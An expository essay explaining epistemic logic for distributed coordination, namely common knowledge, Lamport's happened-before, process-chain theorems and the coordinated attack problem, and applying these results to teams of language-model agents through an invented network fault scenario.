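# Common knowledge, timing and joint action among AI agents

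## What it means for agents to know something and to act together

Common knowledge is the state in which everyone in a group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment in a 1967 technical report, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis two years later, in a book on social conventions. Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1980s because programs on separate machines often have to act together, yet each has access only to its own memory and the messages it receives. Designers of these programs were already talking informally about what one machine "knows" of another. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave precise definitions to these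 informal ideas and proved that some kinds of joint action require common knowledge.

Teams of AI agents are in much the same position. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, and the surrounding software supplies the model's inputs and carries out its outputs. Agents working on the same job send each other messages, wait for each other, and sometimes have to act at the same moment. What must each agent know about the others before it acts, and how much of that can it learn from a clock instead of a message?

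### A network with a fault

An invented network makes the definitions easier to follow. A monitor, M, watches a server and detects a fault at time 0. Two writers, W1 and W2, save records to that server. They must pause together, because their records fall out of step if only one of them stops. Two switchers, T1 and T2, must then redirect incoming traffic to a spare server, also together, and not before the writers have paused. A relay, R, can pass messages on. The network has these one-way channels and no others:

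| Channel | Maximum delivery time |
|---|---|
| M to W1 | 3 |
| M to W2 | 5 |
| M to T1 | 10 |
| M to T2 | 10 |
| M to R | 9 |
| R to T1 | 2 |
| R to T2 | 2 |

A message can take any number of time steps from one up to the maximum. Neither writer can send messages, so the switchers have to act after two agents they never hear from.

The fault is a trigger, meaning an outside event that nobody could have predicted from anything earlier. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (Ben-Zvi, 2011) illustrates why this matters with two people, Zoe and Xerxes. If Zoe has agreed to collect Xerxes at 7:45, both need only look at the clock. If Zoe will come only if her work meetings end by 6:50, Xerxes may go outside at 7:45 and find nobody there. Similarly, if the writers paused and the switchers redirected every day at noon, the four of them would need no messages, but they do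 need messages to respond to a fault they can't predict.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

The formal definition of knowledge starts from the agent's local state. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the local state should contain whatever local information the agent may use when deciding what to do. For a language-model agent, that suggests the local state is the text the software passes to the model, plus any stored notes the agent can consult. A message that has dropped out of both is no longer part of the local state.

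A global state consists of every agent's local state together with the state of the environment, which covers such things as messages still in transit. A run is one complete history, with a global state for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system, R, is the set of all runs that could happen, given the agents' programs and the properties of the network. A point (r, t) is time t in run r. Two points are indistinguishable to agent i if i has the same local state at both. Then:

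*K_i φ ("agent i knows φ") holds at (r, t) exactly when φ holds at every point of R that i cannot distinguish from (r, t).*

Suppose M sends W1 a message at time 0 and it arrives at time 2. Whether M knows at time 3 that W1 has it depends on which runs R includes, as well as on what actually happened. If R includes runs in which the message is still on its way at time 3, M does not know, because its local state is the same in those runs as in the actual one. If every run in R respects the delivery limit of 3 and M can read the time, M does know.

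The agents' programs shape that set too. Moses describes four agents in a line, each holding a number, where agent 1 must print the largest. Agent 1 holds 75 and receives the message that agent 2 holds 100. If agent 3 might hold 150, agent 1 does not yet know the maximum. But if every agent passes along the larger of its own number and the number it received from further down the line, agent 1 knows from the same message that the maximum is 100. So what an agent can learn from a message depends on the rule the sender follows. Teammates can therefore infer less from the messages of a language-model agent that follows no fixed rule, however clearly it writes.

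This definition of knowledge does not require belief or awareness. Moses calls it "completely external" and applies it to a bedside lamp, where a switch in the OFF position knows that the lamp is not lit. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) ascribes knowledge even to wires. In this odd sense of the word, knowledge can never be false, because the actual point is one of the points at which φ has to hold. A confident but mistaken report is therefore not knowledge. An agent also counts as knowing everything that follows from its information, including conclusions it could never work out. Fagin and colleagues accept that this is not enough for an agent that has to act on its knowledge, because such an agent must also compute what it knows.

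Assuming that agents have all the knowledge their complete histories give them is useful for proving limits, though. As Halpern and Moses point out, if agents cannot perform an action with all that knowledge, they cannot perform it at all. Better reasoning does not help an agent whose information is insufficient to settle the question.

### Knowledge about knowledge

"W1 knows that the fault occurred" is itself a fact, so T1 can know it or not. If T1 does, that is nested knowledge, written K_T1 K_W1 φ. Ben-Zvi reads such a formula to mean that T1's local state is ample evidence that W1's local state is ample evidence for φ.

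For a group G, E_G φ means that everyone in G knows φ. Repeating the operator gives E²φ (everyone knows that everyone knows φ), E³φ, and in general Eᵏφ. Common knowledge, C_G φ, is the endless conjunction

*C_G φ = E_G φ and E_G² φ and E_G³ φ and so on.*

A second definition avoids the endless list. It treats common knowledge as a fixed point, a state that appears in its own description:

*C_G φ holds exactly when E_G(φ and C_G φ) holds.*

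Under the fixed-point definition, C_G φ means that everyone in the group G knows both φ and C_G φ. (Strictly, C_G φ is the greatest solution of the equation X = E(φ ∧ X), the one that holds at the most points.) The logician Jon Barwise argued in *Three Views of Common Knowledge* that this definition is not equivalent in general to the one requiring Eᵏφ for every k, and that the fixed point is the better analysis of the everyday notion. The two definitions do agree within the framework of runs. If agent i knows Eᵏφ for every k, then all those facts hold at every point i cannot rule out. So C_G φ holds at all those points, which means that i knows C_G φ.

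Halpern and Moses also describe a graph that makes common knowledge easier to check. Its nodes are the points of the system, and a link labelled i joins any two points that agent i cannot tell apart. At a given point, agent i knows φ exactly when φ holds at every point one i-link away. The group has common knowledge of φ there exactly when φ holds at every point that can be reached through a chain of its members' links, however long the chain.

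### Two muddy children

The standard illustration is a puzzle about children with mud on their foreheads. In the two-child version, Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead," and then asks repeatedly whether either of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time. Both say no the first time and yes the second.

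Both children could already see that the father's statement, p, was true, but if he had not said it, they would have answered no forever. There are four possibilities: both children are muddy, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. In fact, both are. Alice sees that Bob is muddy, so she cannot tell "both" from "only Bob". In "only Bob", Bob would see that Alice is clean, and he could not tell that situation from "neither". Two links therefore lead from "both" to "neither", where p is false. Everyone knows p, but Alice does not know that Bob knows p, so E²p does not hold.

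The announcement rules out "neither" for both children at once, and p becomes common knowledge. Bob would now answer yes to the first question in "only Bob", so when he answers no, Alice can rule that situation out, which leaves "both". Bob reasons about Alice in the same way. If the father had said nothing, Bob would have answered no even in "only Bob", and Alice would have learned nothing from his answer.

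The father's statement makes p common knowledge because he says it in public. Fagin and colleagues imagine him instead taking each child aside and saying the same sentence privately. Alice then still cannot rule out that she is clean and that Bob, who would see no mud, does not know p. They then suppose that each child has secretly hidden a microphone on the others. Every child now knows that every child has heard the father, but p is still not common knowledge, because no child knows about anyone else's microphone.

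With only two children, the microphones would be enough to solve the puzzle. For k muddy children, Eᵏ⁻¹p holds before the father speaks, and they need only Eᵏp, which is weaker than common knowledge. Other tasks do require common knowledge. The standard example is two generals who must attack at the same moment and can communicate only by messengers who may be captured.

The reasoning also depends on unstated assumptions, such as Alice knowing that Bob answers truthfully. If she is unsure of this, she cannot conclude anything from his "no", even if he is honest. Teams of AI agents can fail at the same step when one agent cannot be sure how another's answers relate to what that other agent has received.

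Replacing the single agents in nested knowledge with groups gives nested common knowledge. In the network with the fault, C_T C_W φ means that the two switchers have common knowledge that the two writers have common knowledge of the fault. Common knowledge in a group of one is that agent's knowledge, so ordinary nested knowledge is the special case in which every group has one member.

### Acting in order, at once, or in groups

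Ben-Zvi defines two coordination tasks that follow a trigger. In an ordered response, every agent on a list acts, and none acts earlier than the agent listed before it. In a simultaneous response, all the agents act at the same time. In both tasks, no agent may act unless the trigger has occurred.

*The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2013) combines the two in an "ordered joint response", in which several groups act in a fixed order and all members of a group act at once. Pausing the writers and then redirecting the traffic is one example, with W1 and W2 as the first group and T1 and T2 as the second.

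"In order" means "no earlier than" in all of these definitions, so ties are allowed. For example, the switchers may redirect at the same step as the writers pause. Ben-Zvi notes that ties also connect the tasks, since W1 and W2 must act together if neither may act earlier than the other. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) treats all three tasks as special cases of a single task with timing limits between agents. Simultaneity is the case where every limit is zero.

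The formal definition of an ordered joint response restricts what may happen if some group acts, but does not require any group to act, so a team that never acts satisfies it. In the network with the fault, however, all four responders must act whenever M detects a fault.

### Clocks and deadlines

In an asynchronous system, a message may take any length of time to arrive, and in the basic model the agents have no clocks. The network in the table would become asynchronous if the right-hand column were removed.

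A bounded-delay system has a known maximum delivery time for every channel, as in the table. Much of the literature calls such systems "synchronous", but Halpern and Moses use that word for systems that work in lockstep phases.

A global clock, which all agents read identically at every moment, is a separate assumption from a deadline for message delivery. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that a deadline without such a clock may not be enough for common knowledge. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a channel that always delivers within ε time units. If the message does not give its sending time and the two share no clock, they never gain common knowledge that she sent it, even if ε is a nanosecond. If they share a clock and the message includes its sending time, m, they have common knowledge at time m + ε that she sent it.

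Ben-Zvi and Moses are slightly inconsistent about whether their model requires a global clock. They remark that it does not, but they also include the current time in every agent's local state, which amounts to giving the agents a global clock. It is safest to read their results as applying to systems with both deadlines and a global clock.

### Proofs, experiments and working systems

A proof about these tasks covers every agent that meets its assumptions, whatever the agent is made of. Ben-Zvi stresses that his main results do not depend on the protocol, the rules the agents follow. If a theorem rules out a guaranteed simultaneous pause under certain conditions, a more capable model cannot guarantee one under those conditions either. The assumptions still need checking. For example, Ben-Zvi and Moses assume deterministic agents, while language models usually choose their words partly at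 random. Their results can probably be extended to such models, since Halpern and Moses write that their own results extend to randomized protocols in a straightforward way if each agent's random draws are counted as part of its history.

A proof that agents cannot be guaranteed to coordinate is consistent with an experiment in which they coordinate in 95 runs out of 100. T1 and T2 might redirect at the right moment by luck, or because messages happened to arrive early. The experiment measures how often particular agents succeed with particular prompts and delays, which is often what a designer most wants to know, but it cannot show that the failed runs are harmless.

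Records from a working system provide evidence about the assumptions because they show whether messages met their deadlines, whether clocks agreed, and whether a received message reached the model that had to act on it. A single message from M that takes four steps to reach W1 refutes the limit of 3, while a million punctual messages only make the limit more plausible.

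## Proofs for systems without clocks: ordered action needs a chain of messages

Suppose that the example network is asynchronous, with no clocks and no limit on delivery time, and that M detects the fault and warns both W2 and T1. Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, proved that the only way T1 can find out that W2 has received its warning is through a chain of messages that leaves M after the fault and passes through W2. Their paper and its 1986 journal version call agents "processes".

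### Which events can influence which

The proof builds on a relation between events that Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, introduced. An event e *happened before* an event e′, or e → e′ for short, in any of these cases:

- e and e′ take place at the same agent, and e comes first.
- e is the sending of a message, and e′ is the receipt of that message.
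- e → e″ and e″ → e′ for some other event e″.

The relation is a partial order, meaning it leaves some pairs of events unordered. If M warns both W2 and T1, the two receipts are unordered, even if one happens an hour before the other.

Ben-Zvi traces the idea to special relativity, where an event cannot influence a distant one before light from the first could reach the second. In an asynchronous system, messages play the part of light. An event e can have caused e′ only if e → e′ holds, and even then e is only a potential cause, because e′ might have happened anyway.

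Lamport used the relation to design "logical clocks". These are counters that the agents raise at each event and attach to their messages, so that e always has a lower number than e′ when e → e′. The counters don't measure elapsed time, so T1 can't use one to work out how long ago M sent the warning.

### Histories that an agent cannot tell apart

Chandy and Misra describe everything that has happened so far as a *computation*, a finite sequence of events. Each event is a send, a receipt or an internal step, and belongs to one agent. Each agent's events must form a history that its program allows, and every receipt must come after the matching send. Computations contain no times, and no two events are simultaneous.

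Two computations x and y are *isomorphic with respect to agent p*, written x [p] y, if p goes through exactly the same events in both. The agent's local state is now its whole history. As before, p knows b at x if b holds at every computation y for which x [p] y.

Consider a computation z with five events:

1. M detects the fault.
2. M sends W2 a warning.
3. M sends T1 a message that there is a fault and that it has warned W2.
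4. W2 receives the warning.
5. T1 receives its message.

At z, W2 knows about the fault, but T1 does not know that W2 knows. Removing event 4 from z leaves another possible computation, y, in which the warning is still on its way. T1 has the same history in both, so z [T1] y, and T1 cannot rule out y at z. W2 has no events in y, just as in the empty computation x, so y [W2] x. Since there is no fault in x, W2 does not know about the fault at y.

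T1 could take and count a million internal steps after event 5. The same steps could follow in y, so the count gives T1 no information about W2.

Suppose W2's program sends T1 a confirmation only after receiving a warning, and T1 receives that confirmation. Deleting event 4 now means also deleting the confirmation, and T1's receipt of it is an event in T1's own history. T1 can therefore rule out y.

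### The theorem on process chains

A *process chain* ⟨P₁ … Pₙ⟩ is a series of events e₁ → e₂ → … → eₙ in which e₁ is at agent P₁, e₂ is at P₂, and so on. If the agents are all different, the process chain is a message chain that passes through them in that order, perhaps with other agents in between.

Isomorphisms can form a series too. Chandy and Misra write x [P₁ P₂] z if some computation y satisfies x [P₁] y and y [P₂] z, and extend the notation to longer lists. In the example, x [W2 T1] z holds because x [W2] y and y [T1] z.

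Their main theorem concerns a computation x and a longer computation z that begins with x:

*Either the events added after x contain a process chain ⟨P₁ … Pₙ⟩, or x [P₁ … Pₙ] z.*

The conference paper omits the proof, but we can build one by deleting events as in the example. Suppose that the added events contain no chain from agent M through agent W2 to agent T1.

We form y from z by deleting every added event that does not lead to an added event at T1. (One event leads to another if it happened before it, and every event leads to itself.) Then y is a possible computation, because every event that leads to a remaining event also remains. We deleted no events at T1, so y [T1] z.

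Next we delete from y every added event that does not lead to an added event at W2, and call the result w. This removes no events at W2, so w [W2] y. If w still contained an added event at M, that event would lead to an added event at W2 that survived the first deletion and so leads to an event at T1. These events would form a chain from M through W2 to T1, and we assumed that there is none. So M has the same history in w as in x, or x [M] w. Combining the steps gives x [M W2 T1] z. The same argument works for a longer list of agents, with more rounds of deletion.

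### How agents gain knowledge

Chandy and Misra then show how nested knowledge at one computation implies knowledge at another linked to it by a series of isomorphisms. Suppose that at z, T1 knows that W2 knows that M knows b, and that x [M W2 T1] z holds through w and y as above. T1 cannot tell z from y, so at y, W2 knows that M knows b. W2 cannot tell y from w, so at w, M knows b. M cannot tell w from x, so M already knew b at x.

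If M did not know b at x, there can be no such series of isomorphisms, and by the main theorem there must be a chain. In general:

*If Pₙ does not know b at x, and at a later computation z P₁ knows that P₂ knows … that Pₙ knows b, then the events in between contain a process chain ⟨Pₙ … P₁⟩.*

This is the knowledge gain theorem. In the fault example, let x be the computation just before M detects the fault. M always knows whether it has detected a fault, so if W2 knows about the fault, W2 also knows that M knows. If T1 ever knows that W2 knows about the fault, then a chain of messages has run from M, after the fault, through W2 to T1.

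The chain is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose W2 sends T1 a routine "still running" message every hundred steps, whatever else has happened. A message sent after the warning reaches W2 completes a chain from M to T1, but T1 would have received the same message without any warning, so it learns nothing about the fault from it. Chandy and Misra prove that when only other agents control a fact, an agent can learn it only by receiving a message, not by sending one or taking an internal step.

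### Why acting in order requires nested knowledge

The knowledge gain theorem is about what agents know, but the switchers' task is about what they do. Moses connects knowledge to action with the knowledge of preconditions principle: if an agent must never perform an action unless φ holds, then it must know φ when it performs the action. In his example, a cash machine may pay only customers with good credit. When it loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn away Alice, who has plenty of money, because it cannot distinguish her from a customer with none. If it paid her, it would also pay that customer.

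Now let agents 1, 2 and 3 respond to a trigger in that order:

- Agent 1 may act only if the trigger has occurred. When it acts, it knows that the trigger has occurred.
- Agent 2 may act only if agent 1 has acted. When it acts, it knows that agent 1 has acted, and therefore that agent 1 knows about the trigger.
- Agent 3 may act only if agent 2 has acted. When it acts, it knows that agent 2 has acted, and therefore that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows about the trigger.

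Moses's version of this proof assumes that an agent's local state determines whether it acts at that moment. He notes that this assumption fails in asynchronous systems, where an agent may be ready to act but still waiting for its turn to move, and says that suitable variants exist.

One variant follows directly from Chandy and Misra's definitions. An agent's history includes its own actions, so an agent that has acted knows that it has. If the agents follow the order in every possible computation, then once agent 3 has acted, agent 2 has also acted in every computation that agent 3 cannot tell from the actual one. This argument does not depend on how agent 3 decides to act, so it also applies to language-model agents that choose partly at random.

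In the network with the fault, W2 must pause before T1 redirects. T1 must therefore know that W2 knows about the fault, which, with no limit on delivery times, requires a chain of messages from M through W2 to T1. W2 has no outgoing channels, so no such chain can form. T1 cannot safely redirect, however long it waits, until someone gives W2 a way to send messages.

Even with that channel, T1 cannot rely on a confirmation that W2 has received the warning if W2 might delay before pausing. In that case, W2 should send its confirmation after it pauses. Moses shows that the agents act in the right order if each one acts as soon as it has the required nested knowledge, and that no correct solution with the same communication can be faster.

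### Why waiting does not help

Nataf and Moses (2026), in *Communication Requirements for Linearizable Registers*, proved a related theorem about real time, as measured by an observer outside the system. For any agent and any moment, all events from which no message chain reaches that agent by that moment could have happened later, by any amount Δ, without any agent ever noticing.

Suppose W2 receives the warning at time 2 and pauses at time 3. T1 receives its message from M at time 4, counts off a large number of its own steps, and redirects at time 1,000. The order is correct in this run. But no message chain runs from W2 to T1, so we can apply the theorem at the moment just after T1 redirects, with Δ set to 1,000. This gives another run in which T1 still redirects at time 1,000 but W2 does not pause until time 1,003. Each agent passes through the same local states in the same order as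 before, so T1 would redirect before W2 pauses. If T1 waited until time 1,000,000 instead, a larger Δ would produce the same failure.

The delayed run is possible because any message sent Δ later is also received Δ later, so no message arrives before it is sent.

Nataf and Moses apply this to a shared register, a stored value that any agent can read or overwrite. They require it to be "linearizable", meaning that its operations must appear to take place one at a time, in an order that agrees with real time. Even an agent that is only writing a new value may need a message chain from earlier reads and writes of other values. Much of the communication therefore establishes timing rather than carrying data. Routing every operation through one coordinating agent provides the chains, but no operation can finish if that agent crashes. If the system must tolerate up to f crashes, each operation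 must have reached more than f agents by the time it finishes.

*Time, Fences and the Ordering of Events in TSO* (Nataf and Moses, 2025) extends the approach from messages to processor memory. TSO, or Total Store Order, is the memory scheme in Intel's x86 processors. When a processor writes a value, the value first enters a private buffer and reaches the shared memory some time later. Programmers can insert a "fence", an instruction that makes the processor wait until its buffer is empty, but fences slow programs down. The paper defines an "occurs-before" relation for this setting and proves that events at different processors have a guaranteed order only if a chain of this relation connects them. Nataf and Moses's *Brief Announcement* adds that a processor can be sure others can see its write only if it gets feedback from another processor or uses a fence or a similar instruction. Engineers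 can use such results to tell when trying to remove a fence is futile.

### What agents can do with message chains alone

Ben-Zvi and Moses observe that message chains are enough for agents in an asynchronous system to carry out single actions in any partial order. Each agent waits until a message chain has reached it from every action that must come before its own.

In the network with the fault, we could add a channel from each writer to each switcher. M then warns both writers. Each writer pauses and then sends a confirmation to both switchers, and each switcher redirects once it has both confirmations. This takes six messages and guarantees that both writers have paused before either switcher redirects, whatever the delays.

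But it does not make the writers pause together. If neither writer may pause before the other, the required order contains a loop, and each would have to wait for the other's confirmation before pausing.

Chains can also require many messages. A team's work has finished when no agent is active and no message is in transit. Chandy and Misra show that detecting this takes, in general, at least as many extra messages as the work itself used. This is partly because an agent sometimes has to send an extra message while work is still going on, since its own history would be the same if everyone else had finished.

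### How agents lose knowledge

The companion theorem covers knowledge that an agent stops having:

*If at x P₁ knows that P₂ knows … that Pₙ knows b, and at a later computation z Pₙ does not know b, then the events in between contain a process chain ⟨P₁ … Pₙ⟩.*

The proof reuses the earlier steps. If there were no chain, x [P₁ … Pₙ] z would hold, and the nested knowledge at x would carry over to z, so Pₙ would still know b. The chain now runs in the opposite direction, starting from P₁.

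For example, let b be the fact that W2 is currently paused, and suppose T1 knows b. W2 cannot resume until a message chain from T1 has reached it. If it resumed earlier, T1 would know something false, which the definition of knowledge rules out. So if W2's program lets it resume at any time, T1 never knew that W2 was currently paused. T1 could learn from the confirmation only that W2 had paused at some point. For T1 to rely on the pause, W2 has to follow a rule of staying paused until T1 releases it.

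For the same reason, no agent can exactly track a changing fact that another agent controls. Chandy and Misra prove that at the moment W2 pauses or resumes, T1 must be unsure whether W2 is paused, and W2 must know that T1 is unsure.

These theorems assume that agents remember their whole histories, but a language-model agent may lose old messages from its context. Chandy and Misra remark that most of their results still apply if isomorphism is defined by agents' current states rather than their histories, but that most do not apply if the model includes time or replaces knowledge with belief.

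### Why agents cannot detect a crash without time-outs

Now suppose that W2 may crash and sends nothing after crashing. T1 can never know that W2 has crashed, because by the knowledge gain theorem it would need a message chain that left W2 after the crash, and there isn't one. T1 can't know that W2 is still running either, since W2 could have crashed a moment ago without changing anything in T1's history.

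This is how Chandy and Misra prove that detecting a failure requires time-outs. A time-out depends on known limits on how slowly agents run and how long messages take, which an asynchronous system lacks. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg propose adding detectors that are allowed to make mistakes. Each agent's detector keeps a list of the agents it currently suspects have crashed.

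A program that gives up on a language-model agent after ten minutes of silence is in the same position unless something guarantees a reply within that time. It may usually be right, but it will sometimes replace an agent that is just slow, and then two agents may be doing the same job.

### Why common knowledge never changes

Chandy and Misra also prove that in their model, a group of two or more agents can neither gain nor lose common knowledge. The proof uses facts that are *local* to an agent, meaning that the agent always knows whether they are true. For example, whether M has detected a fault is local to M.

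If a fact is local to two different agents, meaning that each always knows whether it is true, then its truth value can never change. Any computation can be built from the empty one by adding one event at a time. Each event belongs to one agent, so it leaves the history of at least one of the two agents unchanged. That agent's knowledge depends only on its history, so it knows the same thing about the fact before and after the event, and the fact's truth value must also be the same. The fact therefore keeps the value it had at the start.

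Common knowledge is local to every member of the group. By the fixed-point definition, if b is common knowledge, each member knows that it is. If b is not common knowledge, no member knows that it is. An agent that does not know something knows that it doesn't, because under this definition of knowledge it does not know it at any computation with the same history. So each member always knows whether b is common knowledge, and b's status can never change.

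The agents can have common knowledge of facts that hold in every computation, such as the rules their programs follow. But the fault is not common knowledge before it occurs, so W1 and W2 can never gain common knowledge of it, however many messages they exchange. They therefore cannot guarantee a simultaneous pause, which requires common knowledge.

The writers cannot achieve even a weaker kind of agreement, in which W1 knows about the fault exactly when W2 does. If this condition held, "W1 knows about the fault" would be local to both writers, so its truth value could never change, and neither writer could ever learn about the fault.

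The proof depends on each event changing the history of only one agent. A global clock breaks that assumption, because each tick changes every agent's local state at the same time.

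## Proofs about simultaneous action: why it requires common knowledge

A global clock can create common knowledge. When it reaches noon, everyone who reads it knows that it is noon, knows that the others know, and so on. Can W1 and W2 guarantee a simultaneous pause once they share a clock? Halpern and Moses worked out the answer in a paper first presented in 1984, where they proved that agents who must act simultaneously need common knowledge, and that on several kinds of network no exchange of messages can create it.

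### Two generals and a messenger

The proofs that simultaneous action requires common knowledge started from the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray set out in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) calls it the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same moment, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals start with no plan to attack, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip takes an hour, and the messenger may get lost or be captured. On this night, he gets through every time.

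General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and General B receives it. A does not know that the message arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A waits for an acknowledgement. B sends one, and it arrives. But B knows that A will not attack without the acknowledgement, so B waits to learn that A has received it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

Suppose the generals agree that three deliveries are enough, and consider four ways the night could go:

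| Run | A's message | B's acknowledgement | A's second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arrives | arrives | arrives |
| 2 | arrives | arrives | lost |
| 3 | arrives | lost | never sent |
| 4 | lost | never sent | never sent |

Both generals attack in run 1. A cannot tell run 1 from run 2, because A never learns what happened to its last message. So A also attacks in run 2, and since neither ever attacks alone, B does too. B cannot tell run 2 from run 3, so both attack in run 3. A cannot tell run 3 from run 4, so both attack in run 4. But B has heard nothing in run 4, and the generals do not attack without communication.

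The same argument works for any number of messages. Zero deliveries are not enough for a coordinated attack. If k deliveries were not enough but k + 1 were, the sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. The receiver would then have to attack without it, so k deliveries would be enough, which contradicts the assumption. Fagin and colleagues note that Yemini and Cohen proved the result in 1979 by induction on the number of messages.

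### Why the generals need common knowledge to attack

Each message delivered between the generals adds one level of nested knowledge. After the first, B knows about the plan; after the second, A knows that B knows; after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows. Halpern and Moses proved that no finite number of levels is enough, because whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, they have common knowledge that they are attacking.

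Let ψ be the fact that both generals are attacking. We first show that whenever ψ holds, both generals know it. Suppose they attack at some point, and take any other point at which A has the same history. A's program is deterministic, so A attacks there as well. The plan is correct, so B attacks there too. So ψ holds at every point A cannot rule out, which means A knows ψ. By the same reasoning, B knows ψ.

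The second step uses what Halpern and Moses call the induction rule:

*If φ implies E(φ and χ) at every point of the system, then φ implies Cχ at every point of the system.*

If φ holds at a point, everyone knows φ and χ there, so both facts hold at every point one link away in the graph, where a link joins two points that some agent cannot tell apart. Since φ holds at those points, everyone knows φ and χ there too, so both facts hold two links away. Repeating this step shows that χ holds at every point that any chain of links can reach, which is what common knowledge of χ means.

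For the generals, we take both φ and χ to be ψ. The first step showed that ψ implies Eψ at every point, so ψ implies Cψ.

The rule requires the implication to hold at every point, not only at the actual one. In the puzzle with two muddy children, everyone knows p (that at least one child is muddy) before the father speaks. But if only Bob were muddy, p would be true and Bob would not know it. The implication fails at that point, so we cannot use the rule.

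The rule also shows that the writers have common knowledge of the reason for acting. W1 and W2 may pause only if a fault has occurred. Let φ be "both writers are pausing" and χ be "a fault has occurred". Whenever both writers pause, each knows φ and χ, so by the rule they have common knowledge of χ. Moses proves more generally that agents who must act simultaneously need common knowledge of every precondition of their actions.

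The first step assumed that A's history determines whether A attacks. This also holds for randomized agents if their histories include their random draws. But if A would attack after one draw and not after another, B has to match A in both cases without having seen the draw. So two agents that must always act together, including language-model agents, cannot leave the decision to a private draw made at the last moment.

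### Why everyone gains common knowledge at the same instant

Each member of a group always knows whether something is common knowledge in the group. Chandy and Misra's proof relies on this fact, and Halpern and Moses use it to conclude that all members must gain common knowledge at the same time.

Suppose that φ is not common knowledge at time t but is at time t + 1. At t + 1, every member knows that φ is common knowledge. If some member had the same history at both times, that member would also have known at t that φ was common knowledge, which is impossible because it wasn't yet true. So every member's history must change in that one step. If W1 receives a message and W2's history doesn't change, the message cannot have created common knowledge between them.

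This also makes common knowledge sufficient for acting together. If W1 and W2 each pause as soon as they know that the fault is common knowledge, they pause at the same moment, because they learn it at the same moment. Fagin and colleagues prove that events that always occur simultaneously for every member of a group are common knowledge when they occur, and that the members of a group always gain common knowledge simultaneously.

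### When messages may be lost or delayed without limit

Halpern and Moses call communication "not guaranteed" if two conditions hold. First, at any time, it is possible that no more messages will ever arrive. Second, if an agent has received nothing for a while, then for all it knows, no other agent has received anything in that time either.

Let r be any run of such a system, and let r⁻ be a run with the same starting conditions and the same clock readings in which no messages have arrived by time t. Their theorem is:

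*A group of two or more agents has common knowledge of a fact at time t in r exactly when it has common knowledge of that fact at time t in r⁻.*

The proof removes deliveries one at a time, as in the table of runs. Some member of the group did not receive the last message to arrive before t, so that member cannot tell r from a run in which the message never arrived. If two points look the same to one member of a group, the group has common knowledge of the same facts at both, because that member always knows which facts are common knowledge. So we can remove the last delivery without changing what is common knowledge, then the one before it, and so on until none are left.

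The generals do not attack when no messages arrive, so in that case they do not have common knowledge that they are attacking. By the theorem, they cannot have it in any other case either, so the only correct plans are those under which nobody ever attacks. Halpern and Moses even rule out plans that guarantee only that if one general attacks, the other will attack eventually.

Common knowledge is defined by an infinite list of facts, but the generals cannot attain it even when a finite list would be enough. Fagin and colleagues show this using a result by Fischer and Immerman. If agents have only finitely many possible local states, common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large enough k. Generals with finite memories eventually lose count of the acknowledgements, so they cannot reach that level k.

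Guaranteed delivery does not help if messages can take any length of time to arrive. The proof uses only the second of the two conditions, which still holds when delays have no limit. At any given time, a delayed message looks the same as a lost one to everyone still waiting for it.

### How close chance can get

These theorems are about guarantees. Halpern and Moses point out that the generals can attack together with high probability under suitable assumptions about the odds of delivery. For example, suppose each messenger has a 1 in 10 chance of being captured, independently of the others. General A sends three messengers and attacks at dawn regardless, and General B attacks only if at least one arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is then 1 in 1,000.

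The odds are worse if an adversary chooses which messages to destroy. Varghese and Lynch studied a version in which the adversary cannot read the messages and the generals exchange them in R rounds. If either general is against attacking, neither may attack, and if both are in favour and every message arrives, both must attack.

In Varghese and Lynch's algorithm, one general picks a random whole number from 1 to R, called the key, and includes it in every message. Each general also keeps a level, which counts how many layers of "I know that you have heard" it has built up. A general attacks if it knows that both are in favour and its level is at least as high as the key. The two levels never differ by more than one, so the generals can disagree only if the key equals the higher level. The adversary cannot see the key, so the probability of disagreement is at most 1/R.

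With 100 rounds, the generals disagree at most 1% of the time, and halving that limit takes 200 rounds. Varghese and Lynch had proved that no algorithm can guarantee a probability of disagreement below 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed the gap by proving that 1/R is the best possible. They also showed that the levels in the algorithm correspond exactly to finite levels of nested knowledge.

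### What a shared clock can and cannot do

The theorem compares two runs with the same clock readings, so it does not rule out common knowledge that comes from a clock. Halpern and Moses remark that agents with a global clock have common knowledge at 5 o'clock that it is 5 o'clock, even if no message ever gets through. So W1 and W2 can pause together at noon every day if they are programmed to. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (2012) notes that ordering actions is just as easy if the protocol fixes the exact times in advance.

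If there is no limit on delivery times, though, the writers cannot use the clock to respond together to a fault. Suppose M detects the fault at time 0 and warns both writers, and both warnings arrive by time 10. In another possible run, M sends the same warnings, but both are still on their way at time 1,000. The writers do not know about the fault in that run, so it is not common knowledge. By the theorem, it is not common knowledge at time 1,000 in the first run either. The same is true at any later time, so the writers can never guarantee a simultaneous pause in response to the fault.

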